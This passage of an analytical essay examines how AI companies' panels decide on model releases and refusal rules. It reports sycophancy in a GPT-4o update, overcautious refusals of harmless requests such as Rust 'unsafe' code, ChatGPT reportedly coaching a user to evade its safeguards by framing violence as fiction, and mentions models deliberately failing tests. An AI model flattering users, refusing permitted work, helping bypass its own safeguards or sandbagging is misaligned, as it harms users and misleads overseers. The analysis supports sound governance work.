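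A newer method, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), lets members talk to each other between two private rounds. For each unknown quantity, each member writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how likely the true value is to fall within that range. The facilitator then shows everyone's answers without names. Members discuss what the question means and what evidence they have, but they don't have to agree. They answer again in private, and the facilitator averages these second answers.

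In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. They scored the answers after the events had happened. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' answers, and the second round improved on the first. Some of the gain came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which was later also a problem in OpenAI's rule on long-range autonomy.

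A release panel could copy this by asking questions that will later have clear answers. It could ask "How many severe jailbreaks will outside testers report within 90 days?" instead of "Are the safeguards sufficient?", which may never have a clear answer. After the 90 days, the company can find out which members' estimates deserve more weight.

Large panels may decide better if they are split into small groups. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Influence probably helped these groups because they could exchange reasons, whereas Lorenz's students saw only one another's numbers. A company with ten reviewers could let two groups of five deliberate separately.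 If the groups reach different verdicts, the case is harder than either group believed.

### Judging one part at a time

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein proposed a procedure for large decisions called the mediating assessments protocol. The panel first lists the separate judgments on which the decision depends. Different analysts then assess each one without knowing the others' findings, where possible by comparison with similar past cases. At the meeting, members take the assessments one at a time, rating each privately, discussing it, and rating it again. They discuss the overall decision only at the end, when they may use their intuition.

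For a release, the list might cover what the model can do, how well the safeguards stop malicious users, whether monitoring would catch the model misbehaving, and how easily the company could withdraw it. Judging these separately keeps an early impression from colouring the rest. Otherwise, a member who has just seen an impressive jailbreak defence may look less critically at the monitoring.

There is little direct evidence for the full protocol, which the book illustrates with an invented company. The support comes mainly from research on job interviews. In the 1950s Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time, before giving an overall impression. The six scores together predicted soldiers' performance much better than the army's earlier interviews had, and the final impression predicted it about as well. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated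 that structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. The method will probably help release panels less, because they have few past cases, while employers make thousands of hires and can see how they turn out.

### How many reviewers are worth having

Once members have revised their judgments, the panel has to combine them. The classic argument for a majority vote is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

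If five reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9 percent, since there are ten ways to pick three people out of five. The chance that exactly four are right is 36.0 percent, and the chance that all five are right is 16.8 percent. A majority is therefore right 83.7 percent of the time, almost 14 percentage points more often than any one reviewer.

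The same arithmetic makes a majority less accurate than its members when each member is usually wrong. If each reviewer is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7 percent of the time, and adding reviewers makes a wrong verdict more likely. Experts can do worse than chance when the evidence misleads them, for example when a model deliberately fails its tests.

A more common problem is that reviewers rely on the same source. Suppose that half the time all five depend on one report, which is right 70 percent of the time, and that the other half they judge independently, which makes the majority right 83.7 percent of the time. Overall, the majority is then right in 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 83.7, or 76.8 percent of cases, and half the benefit of having five reviewers is lost. With eleven such reviewers the figure rises only to about 81 percent, and it would stay below 85 percent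 however many were added. Staff who share a financial stake in the launch may also make the same mistakes, even when they read different reports.

SAG's members all start from the same Capabilities Report. Adding one member who had studied the model directly, or had read an outside tester's raw results, would probably improve the verdict more than adding several who had read only the report.

### When every condition passes and the release fails

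Many release rules set several conditions, and majority votes on such rules can give contradictory answers. Suppose a company may release a model only if its safeguards hold and its monitoring works. Three reviewers vote as follows.

| Reviewer | Do the safeguards hold? | Does the monitoring work? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

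The panel contradicts itself even though every reviewer is consistent. It affirms both conditions by two votes to one, but by the same margin it rejects the release that those conditions allow. Lawyers had noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method, majority voting or otherwise, can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, counts all members equally and treats every proposition in the same way.

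A panel therefore has to choose whether to vote on the conditions or on the outcome. Voting on the conditions gives a verdict with reasons attached, so the company knows what to fix after a rejection. But it gives great influence to whoever writes the list of conditions. If there are five conditions and each of five reviewers doubts a different one, every condition passes four to one, although all five reviewers think the company should not release the model.

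Voting on the outcome is more cautious. Suppose five reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time about each of two conditions, and all these judgments are independent. The panel would then have these probabilities of releasing the model.

| What is true of the model | Panel votes on conditions | Panel votes on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Only one holds | 13.6% | 6.6% |
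| Neither holds | 2.7% | 0.6% |

When one condition fails, a vote on the outcome is about half as likely to approve the model as a vote on the conditions, but it also rejects more than half of the models that deserve approval. That trade-off seems acceptable for a release the company cannot undo. For a change to a refusal filter, a vote on the conditions is probably better because staff can see which part to repair. A panel can also take both votes and, if they disagree, go back to the evidence before anyone announces a verdict.

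### Majority, consensus, chair or veto

How many objections should it take to stop a release? The next table again assumes five independent reviewers, who each recognise a dangerous model 70 percent of the time and object to a safe one 30 percent of the time.

| Objections needed to block | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One (single-member veto) | 99.8% | 83.2% |
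| Two | 96.9% | 47.2% |
| Three (majority) | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Five (all must object) | 16.8% | 0.2% |

"Consensus" can describe either the top row or the bottom one. If everyone must agree before a release, any member can veto it, but if everyone must agree before the panel blocks a release, a single supporter can stop it from blocking a dangerous model. A panel that promises to work by consensus has therefore said little about how cautious it is until it also settles what happens when consensus fails. For SAG, OpenAI's rule against filibusters lets leadership go ahead without the panel.

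The best threshold depends on how often dangerous models reach the panel. Suppose again that a wrongful release does 19 units of harm and a wrongful hold does 1. If 10 percent of the models are dangerous, a majority vote does the least expected harm, about 0.46 units per case. Requiring two objections does 0.48, and a single-member veto does 0.75. If 30 percent are dangerous, the two-objection rule does the least harm at 0.51, compared with 0.60 for the veto and 1.04 for the majority vote. The two-objection rule does reasonably well in both cases, so it is attractive to a panel that doesn't know how dangerous the next model will be.

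Real members won't vote this mechanically. In 1998 the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer pointed out a flaw in unanimous juries that applies equally to vetoes. When one objection is enough to block a release, a member's vote affects the result only if everyone else approves. A member with doubts may reason that four capable colleagues found nothing wrong and drop the objection. If everyone thinks this way, a veto offers much less protection than the table implies. If members commit to their votes before hearing the others', they at least can't change them in response to the count. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a similar practice for its outside drug advisers, who vote simultaneously and then explain their votes.

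A chair who decides alone loses most of the benefit of having a panel, because the panel is then right only as often as the chair. A chair who follows the majority unless there is a specific reason not to will do better, and can still act quickly. This arrangement is acceptable for SAG as long as leadership receives each member's judgment along with the chair's conclusion. Otherwise, a four-to-one vote against release could reach the chief executive as a recommendation to release with conditions.

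Anthropic's procedure works more like a pair of vetoes, because the chief executive and the RSO must both approve. If the two were independent and each right 70 percent of the time, they would stop 91 percent of dangerous models and 51 percent of safe ones. They work closely together and read the same Risk Report, so the true figures are probably closer to those for one careful person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

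OpenAI faced a problem of combining evidence when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

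Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these complaints alone, but decided that the positive signals from users mattered more. It later called this the wrong decision. Its account of the episode did not name the people who made the decision.

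The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest failure was that OpenAI trusted the numbers over its testers. That is a fair criticism, but always siding with the testers would be a poor rule. Testers who try enough updates will find something slightly odd in many of them, and OpenAI has not published how often such unease turned out to matter. If testers complain about half of all harmless updates, a complaint on its own is weak evidence.

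The stronger criticism is that OpenAI treated two related measures of user approval as independent evidence. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. It then relied on an A/B test of whether a small group of users liked the result. A flattering model will do well on both, so the agreement between them should have added little to the panel's confidence. The testers had a different kind of evidence, which weighed against the update.

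OpenAI also had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy and had not told testers to look for it, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. So the people deciding heard about a specific danger as a vague complaint about tone. Under the mediating assessments protocol, somebody would have had to answer "Does the model flatter users?" as a separate question before anyone brought up the favourable numbers.

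OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight. The promise included no threshold for how many uneasy testers it takes to stop an update. A simple rule would let any two testers force a short delay while staff build a test for whatever bothered them. A week's wait does little harm when customers already have the model being updated.

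### AI models as reviewers

AI reviewers could read every report in full and write a judgment within minutes, and a company could run dozens of them, but that doesn't settle whether their votes should count. Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which one of their ten human researchers was confident that one proposal was much better. They estimated that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, and the lowest-scoring model did so 41 percent of the time.

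With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance. It did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one responded to it, despite instructions not to. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

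General ability doesn't seem to be enough to do well on TASTE. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues noted that both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. A score as low as 41 percent may be bad luck on a small test, or the model may have consistent preferences that differ from the researchers'.

*TASTE* measures agreement with people, who can be wrong. The humans also had an advantage because they could talk and revise their scores, while the models answered alone. Commenters on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* asked whether the models should have debated too, and one calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

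An AI reviewer can also look better than it is if the company checks only its average error. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI scores for research proposals with those of a human panel. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, differed from the panel's scores by an average of 0.48 points, compared with 0.57 for individual human reviewers. Yet the AI judges did not consistently distinguish stronger proposals from weaker ones. A reviewer who gives every proposal three out of five can have a low average error without helping the panel choose. Before using an AI reviewer on release cases, a company should test whether it ranks past cases correctly and whether its answers stay the same when the evidence is presented in a different order.

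Running many copies of one model doesn't solve this, because the copies share their training and much of their bias. Fifty copies that agree may deserve little more weight than one, and the problem is worse when the model under review is closely related to the reviewer. For now, AI models seem more useful for preparing the discussion than for voting. Seventeen percent of the disagreements in the TASTE recordings began when somebody misread a proposal. Before the panel meets, a model could check members' written judgments against the reports for such errors and list the facts that only one member mentioned.

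## Deciding what a model should refuse

When a panel approves a release, staff can carry out the decision by switching on access. A refusal decision is harder because it covers questions that nobody has asked yet. Staff have to implement it through several layers, each of which can fail separately.

### From verdict to behaviour

A panel starts with the written policy, which at OpenAI is mainly the Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule has an authority level, which determines who can override it. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid help with catastrophic or physical harm and with breaking the law. Users and developers can override the defaults, which apply when nobody has expressed a preference. A hard rule forbids helping a user make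 a bomb, but a user who asks the model to roast them overrides a default against abuse. A panel therefore has to decide whether the model should refuse a request and whether anyone may change that answer.

OpenAI illustrates its rules by pairing difficult requests with a good reply and a bad one. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the good reply provides the plan and the bad one starts by discussing the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI uses few examples and picks them from near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies.

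Staff then train the model to follow the policy. OpenAI admits that this training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. A model may also learn the right answer for the wrong reason and behave differently in a new situation. A panel therefore can't assume its verdict took effect just because the text changed. OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios for comparing behaviour with the text, and a panel should ask for results on the rule it changed.

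Classifiers, separate programs that check conversations, catch some of what training misses. For Astra, OpenAI used them alongside trained refusals and a later search for abusive accounts. Companies can also apply different rules to different people. OpenAI gives approved defenders looser settings and accounts it considers risky stricter ones, so two people can send Astra the same prompt and get different answers.

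### One request, four possible answers

A user might paste in a notice about a flaw in widely used server software and ask for a program that exploits it, called a proof-of-concept exploit. A defender may need one to check a repair or to persuade a manager to take a service offline. An attacker could use the same program with few changes, and might give the same reason for requesting it.

A full refusal is the easiest policy to test, but the defender gets nothing and may switch to a model with weaker safeguards. In a partial answer, the model explains the flaw, the affected versions and how serious it is, but leaves out the attack. An attacker probably learns little more from this than from the public notice. The model can also offer a safer alternative that meets the same need, such as a patch or a script that looks for the vulnerable version. Many defenders need nothing more, although it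 won't help someone whose software supplier denies that the flaw matters. Under verified access, the model writes the full exploit, but only for people whose identity and work the company has checked.

OpenAI combined these options when it launched Astra in September 2026. According to a company statement in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, defenders could use the public version for secure code review and patching, but it would refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI reserved the creation of full exploits for approved testers and, later, vetted defenders. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including in work with no obvious connection to security.

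Astra's completion rates for such requests, 2.4 percent under the ordinary safeguards and 92 percent under the settings for approved defenders, allow a rough count of the errors. Suppose a million such requests arrive, 990,000 from defenders and 10,000 from attackers, and the model can't tell them apart. The remaining figures are assumptions:

- Verified accounts send 60 percent of the defenders' requests and 1 percent of the attackers'.
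- A patch and a version check satisfy half of the defenders who don't get an exploit.
- The same help lets 2 percent of the refused attackers build an exploit themselves.

| Policy | Exploits that reach attackers | Defenders' requests left unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Write exploits for everyone | 9,200 | 79,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 240 | 966,000 |
| Offer everyone a patch and a check | 435 | 483,000 |
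| Write exploits for verified users and refuse the rest | 330 | 434,000 |
| Write exploits for verified users and offer the rest a patch and a check | 523 | 241,000 |

The best policy depends on how many unmet requests from defenders the panel considers as bad as one exploit in an attacker's hands. Two members who both call themselves cautious may give numbers that differ a hundredfold. Below about 19, the model should write exploits for everyone. Between 19 and 1,000, the combined policy in the last row does the least harm, and between 1,000 and about 5,900, the panel should drop the patch and the check. Only members whose number is above 5,900 should vote to refuse everyone.

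The table counts individual requests, but attackers can try repeatedly. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 2.4 percent chance of success, would give an attacker a 38 percent chance of getting an exploit. OpenAI's stricter treatment of risky accounts may therefore matter more than small improvements in the refusal rate. Verification also leaves out some of the people who most need help, such as volunteers who maintain widely used free software but have no employer to vouch for them.

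Panels are likely to underestimate wrongful refusals because nobody investigates them. An attack that used Astra would be in the news, while a defender who gave up after a refusal and patched the server a week late would probably not complain.

### When the principles conflict

The exploit request puts two parts of the Model Spec in conflict, because OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions and also to avoid facilitating harm. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three AI models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user with thirty minutes until a board meeting wants a paragraph promising, without caveats,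 that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, of which they analysed a varied set of 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each one. For each request, Claude 4 Opus drew up a scale of possible replies, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and placed the models' replies on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

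Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since the four companies want different things from their models. But five of the models came from OpenAI and shared one Model Spec. Three AI judges read the whole Spec and decided by majority whether each reply complied with it. In a random sample of scenarios, all five models complied 76 percent of the time and all five failed 1.1 percent of the time. In scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another, those figures were 18 percent and 5.1 percent. If five models try different approaches and all of them break the rules, the rules may not permit any answer.

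The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48 percent of 5,000 replies, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so with about 36 percent. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of replies. Random guessing at these rates would produce about 52 percent agreement, so the overall agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 percent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 percent of the time if one judge's objection was enough. A company that reports a compliance rate should therefore also report its voting rule.

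Most of the judges' disagreements were about how to interpret the Spec. In one case, a model declined to rewrite a user's great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal because the Spec allows a model to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the Spec also lets users transform their own material. Human reviewers could split in the same way.

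The study also found a gap in how the Spec treats partial help. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others offered nothing. The judges rated all the replies compliant, so a panel looking only at compliance would have missed that some were much more useful.

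Zhang and colleagues also found clear mistakes. Larger models refused to write code using "unsafe", which is a standard feature of the programming language Rust despite its name, while smaller models answered. This suggests that extra safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. A classifier on Claude 4 Opus blocked a study plan for synthetic biology.

Their most debatable example is an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which all five OpenAI models refused to write. The researchers considered the refusals inconsistent with the tobacco example, but a panel could reasonably treat the two requests differently, because a tobacco company's business plan can be accurate, while the essay's central claim is false.

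The study has limits as evidence about refusals. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so conflicts are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. They also include too few truly dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, because safety measures blocked many attempts to generate them. The judges were AI models, and several researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though OpenAI's Spec was the only detailed public one.

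### Meta's chatbot standards

A company can also write and approve a clear rule that is badly wrong. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should accept when they built and trained Meta's AI products. Under these standards, a chatbot could engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. It could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and produce false claims about a living person if it added a disclaimer.

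According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that it was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages about romantic conversations with children, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules on such conversations inconsistently. He also said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to share the new version.

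Stone's explanation is hard to accept in full. The passages came with worked examples, and the document barred language that presented a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line. In a letter to Meta published by his office, Senator Markey called the episode inexplicable and unacceptable and again urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots.

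Meta's standards did contain sensible ways to refuse. If a user wanted a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the image generator could instead show her holding an enormous fish. But this level of detail may be part of the problem, because reviewers who work through hundreds of examples compare each one with its neighbours and may never ask whether a company's chatbot should flirt with children at all. Line-by-line review can also miss a distinction that Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, drew when she told Reuters that a company that produces troubling material itself is in a different position from one that lets a user post it.

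OpenAI also has people from several departments approve changes to its Model Spec. This spreads knowledge, but Meta's experience suggests that sign-off from many departments is weak evidence that anyone examined the worst page.

### Adult mode

In February 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that OpenAI's plans included a mode that would allow some adult content in appropriate contexts. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported that the announcement surprised OpenAI's staff and came only hours after the company introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being.

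The council met company representatives in January 2026 and learned that OpenAI was going ahead with erotic chats despite the council's reservations. The members objected unanimously. *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that members mainly feared that the chats would make some users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

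Adult mode is a form of verified access, so its safety depends heavily on how well OpenAI can tell who is an adult. The company's age-prediction system at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be up to 12 million people, although not all of them would look for erotica. OpenAI could lower the figure by requiring stronger evidence of adulthood, but it would then turn away more adults or ask them for identity documents. To judge this trade-off, a panel needs to know how often the system mistakes minors for adults and how often it mistakes adults for minors.

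OpenAI replied that it planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video, and a spokeswoman compared the text to smut rather than pornography. She said the age-prediction system was similar to others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. OpenAI also trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and had a plan to monitor long-term effects.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, planned for the first quarter, but still intended to go ahead later. It gave other products as the reason, while the Journal's sources also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. It is hard to know how much the advisers contributed to the delay. They had no power to stop the feature, and OpenAI consulted them after its chief executive had publicly promised it, when agreeing with them would have meant an embarrassing retreat.

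### Tumbler Ridge

Sometimes a company must decide what to do about the person who asked, as well as how the model should answer. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarised the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards for involving police. Leadership decided not to report the user, and OpenAI banned the account.

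On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at home and six at a secondary school. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who confirmed this to the Canadian Press, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI defended the earlier decision by citing its threshold, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

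The rarity of attackers is a serious argument for a strict threshold for police referrals. Suppose one in every 10,000 flagged accounts belongs to a future attacker, and reviewers refer 90 percent of attackers and 5 percent of everyone else. For every 10,000 flagged accounts, police would receive about 500 mistaken referrals and have a 90 percent chance of receiving the right one. OpenAI also worried about users' privacy and the distress of an unjustified police visit. People who fear such a visit may stop describing dark thoughts to anybody.

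But a referral can be more useful to police than the reviewers realize. Officers had visited this user's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's staff presumably didn't know that, and the police didn't know about the chats. Either set of facts might have seemed inconclusive alone. A company that refers a user only when it finds an imminent plan in the messages is assuming that the messages contain most of the relevant evidence.

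In a letter to the Canadian government later that February, OpenAI said it had made its referral criteria more flexible since the attack, because a dangerous user may not mention a target, a method and a time. It had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. It had also discovered that the user kept using ChatGPT after the ban by opening a second account. Altman apologised to the town in April.

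In September, Mother Jones published an account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to the magazine, ChatGPT advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) noted that the magazine did not describe its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that the journalist was still waiting for answers from the company.

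If the account is accurate, the model helped the user get around its own refusal. Models often explain a refusal and suggest another way to ask, which usually helps honest users. Before approving a refusal rule, a panel should have testers ask the model how to get the forbidden answer.

### The Model Spec of October 2026

In early 2025, OpenAI intended one section of its Model Spec to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company did so because models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

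Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values:

- Faithfulness to human intent, the foundation, means understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them, within the limits OpenAI sets.
- Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, does and is unsure about.
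- Human agency is about leaving people better able to make up their own minds and carry out their decisions.
- Care covers the situation of everyone an action touches, the norms of the setting and the reliability of the work.

OpenAI also retired most of its detailed rules on style and added guidance on using context. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model may consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets the user correct it. Such context could also improve refusals. A user who has spent a month repairing a company's servers is more plausibly a defender than one whose only request is for an exploit.

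The update changed less than the announcement suggests. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged. In describing the purpose of its highest-level rules, OpenAI put less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting privacy and preventing lawbreaking, which thezvi disliked. News reports, including CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, compared the update to the written constitution Anthropic uses for Claude. But thezvi thought the two documents differed more than before, because OpenAI still relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character.

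### Rules or judgment

The case for relying on a model's judgment starts with the limits of rules. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions in a detailed Spec, and every added rule can conflict with the existing ones. Meta's standards show how a long list of permitted replies can make a terrible one look routine. The Tumbler Ridge threshold failed partly because it specified in advance what a dangerous user would reveal. A model that understands why a rule exists might handle a case that the rule's writers didn't foresee.

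In March 2026, OpenAI made a good case against relying on judgment. It argued that intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong, but doesn't determine how to trade values off against each other. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would set every boundary itself. OpenAI also expected ambiguity to cause more harm as models became more capable and acted more independently. Both documents allow for rules and judgment, so they differ mostly in emphasis.

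Written rules also make outside criticism easier. Reuters could show what Meta had approved because Meta had written it down. A general instruction to act with care would not have shown what the company allowed. Judgment is also easier to manipulate than rules, because a model that gives weight to context will also give weight to false claims, such as that the user is a defender or is writing a novel.

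Moving towards judgment makes the remaining examples more important, and thezvi's main complaint is that many of the new ones are too easy. In one, a self-described committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and few people would dispute that the model should not slant its answer. The exploit request, or the chikungunya grant from a virologist working openly, would show staff and outsiders much more about how OpenAI weighs its values against one another.

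Firm rules seem better where one answer can do great harm and the user has a reason to lie, as with exploits and dangerous biology. Judgment works better where the user bears most of the consequences, as with tone or a blunt opinion on a business plan. Adult content fits neither category well, because the main danger is to minors who pass as adults, and a model that judges an adult's wishes well can still be wrong about the user's age.

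Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two approaches. OpenAI could run one by training one copy of a model on the August 2026 text and another on the October text, then giving both the stress-test scenarios. If the October copy refused fewer harmless requests without helping more attackers, that would be good evidence for the change. The judges would also have to agree more often than they did in 2025, or the result would depend too much on who was judging.

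## Writing down the reasons and the dissent

If a company's only record of a decision is "approved, May 12", nobody can later tell whether the panel misjudged the evidence or was unlucky. Attendees may also remember the meeting differently, as OpenAI's executives did over GPT-4 Turbo.

### What a usable record contains

A record is usable if somebody who missed the meeting can see why the panel decided as it did and check whether the reasons still hold. It needs the question, the rule as the panel interpreted it, the evidence members saw, a finding on each condition, the verdict, any dissent, the conditions that would reopen the case, and each member's declared interests. The table shows a record from an invented company deciding whether to release an invented coding model, Tern 3.

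| Entry | What the panel wrote |
|---|---|
| Question | May we offer Tern 3 to all paying customers on May 12, running only on our own servers? We also considered offering it only to verified security professionals, or waiting until June. |
| Rule as interpreted | Our policy requires strong safeguards for a model that can automate attacks on well-defended networks. We took "can" to mean succeeding in at least one attempt in ten with our testers' best tools. |
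| Evidence | Capabilities Report, version 3 (May 2); Safeguards Report, version 2 (May 4); logs of 40 simulated attacks. We did not have the outside tester's results, which are due on May 20. |
| Findings | The model meets the threshold: yes, 5–0 (12 of 40 attacks succeeded). The filter is strong enough: yes, 4–1 (it stopped 291 of 300 jailbreaks). We can withdraw the model within an hour: yes, 5–0 (a drill on April 28 took 35 minutes). |
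| Verdict | Release with the filter on, 4–1. Before the meeting, members A to E privately put the chance of a severe jailbreak within 90 days at 2, 3, 3, 5 and 20 percent. |
| Dissent | E would wait for the outside tester, because the team that built the filter also wrote all 300 jailbreaks. The majority replied that staff can retrain the filter within a day. |
| Reopen if | The outside tester gets past the filter in more than 5 percent of attempts, someone uses the model in a confirmed attack, or we give the model new tools. Otherwise, review on November 12. |
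| Interests | All five members are employees and own shares. C manages the team that built the filter. |

Suppose an auditor reads this in August. Twelve successes in 40 attacks is 30 percent, so the model meets the threshold as the panel read it. If "can" had meant succeeding in most attempts, the same result would have put the model below the threshold, and the policy would not have required the filter. The auditor can see that the finding depends on how the panel read "can", and can ask whether the panel read it the same way for the previous model.

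The auditor can also check whether C's conflict of interest affected the outcome. C voted on a filter that C's own team had built, but the condition would still pass 3–1 without that vote. C is also unlikely to have persuaded the others, because A, B and D wrote down low estimates before the meeting.

E's objection is factual, so the outside tester can settle much of it. If the tester gets past the filter in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7 percent, the case reopens without anybody having to admit a mistake. If the panel had written "reopen if there is significant new information", somebody would have had to argue that 7 percent was significant while the product was already on sale.

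Ninety days without a problem would not prove E wrong, since E thought there was an 80 percent chance of that. Ten similar releases would be more informative. If the true risk each time were 20 percent, the chance of no problems in all ten would be about 11 percent, compared with 74 percent if the risk were 3 percent. A company can make this comparison only if it keeps records of releases where nothing went wrong.

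A refusal verdict needs the same entries, plus several example requests the model should refuse and several it should answer, with the response the panel wants for each. Staff have to turn the verdict into training and tests, and without these examples they will invent their own.

### What developers record and publish

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to documenting the reports SAG receives, the decision SAG makes and the reasons for it. Employees may request a summary, but it covers only the test results and SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards. An employee could therefore learn that SAG recommended a release without learning why.

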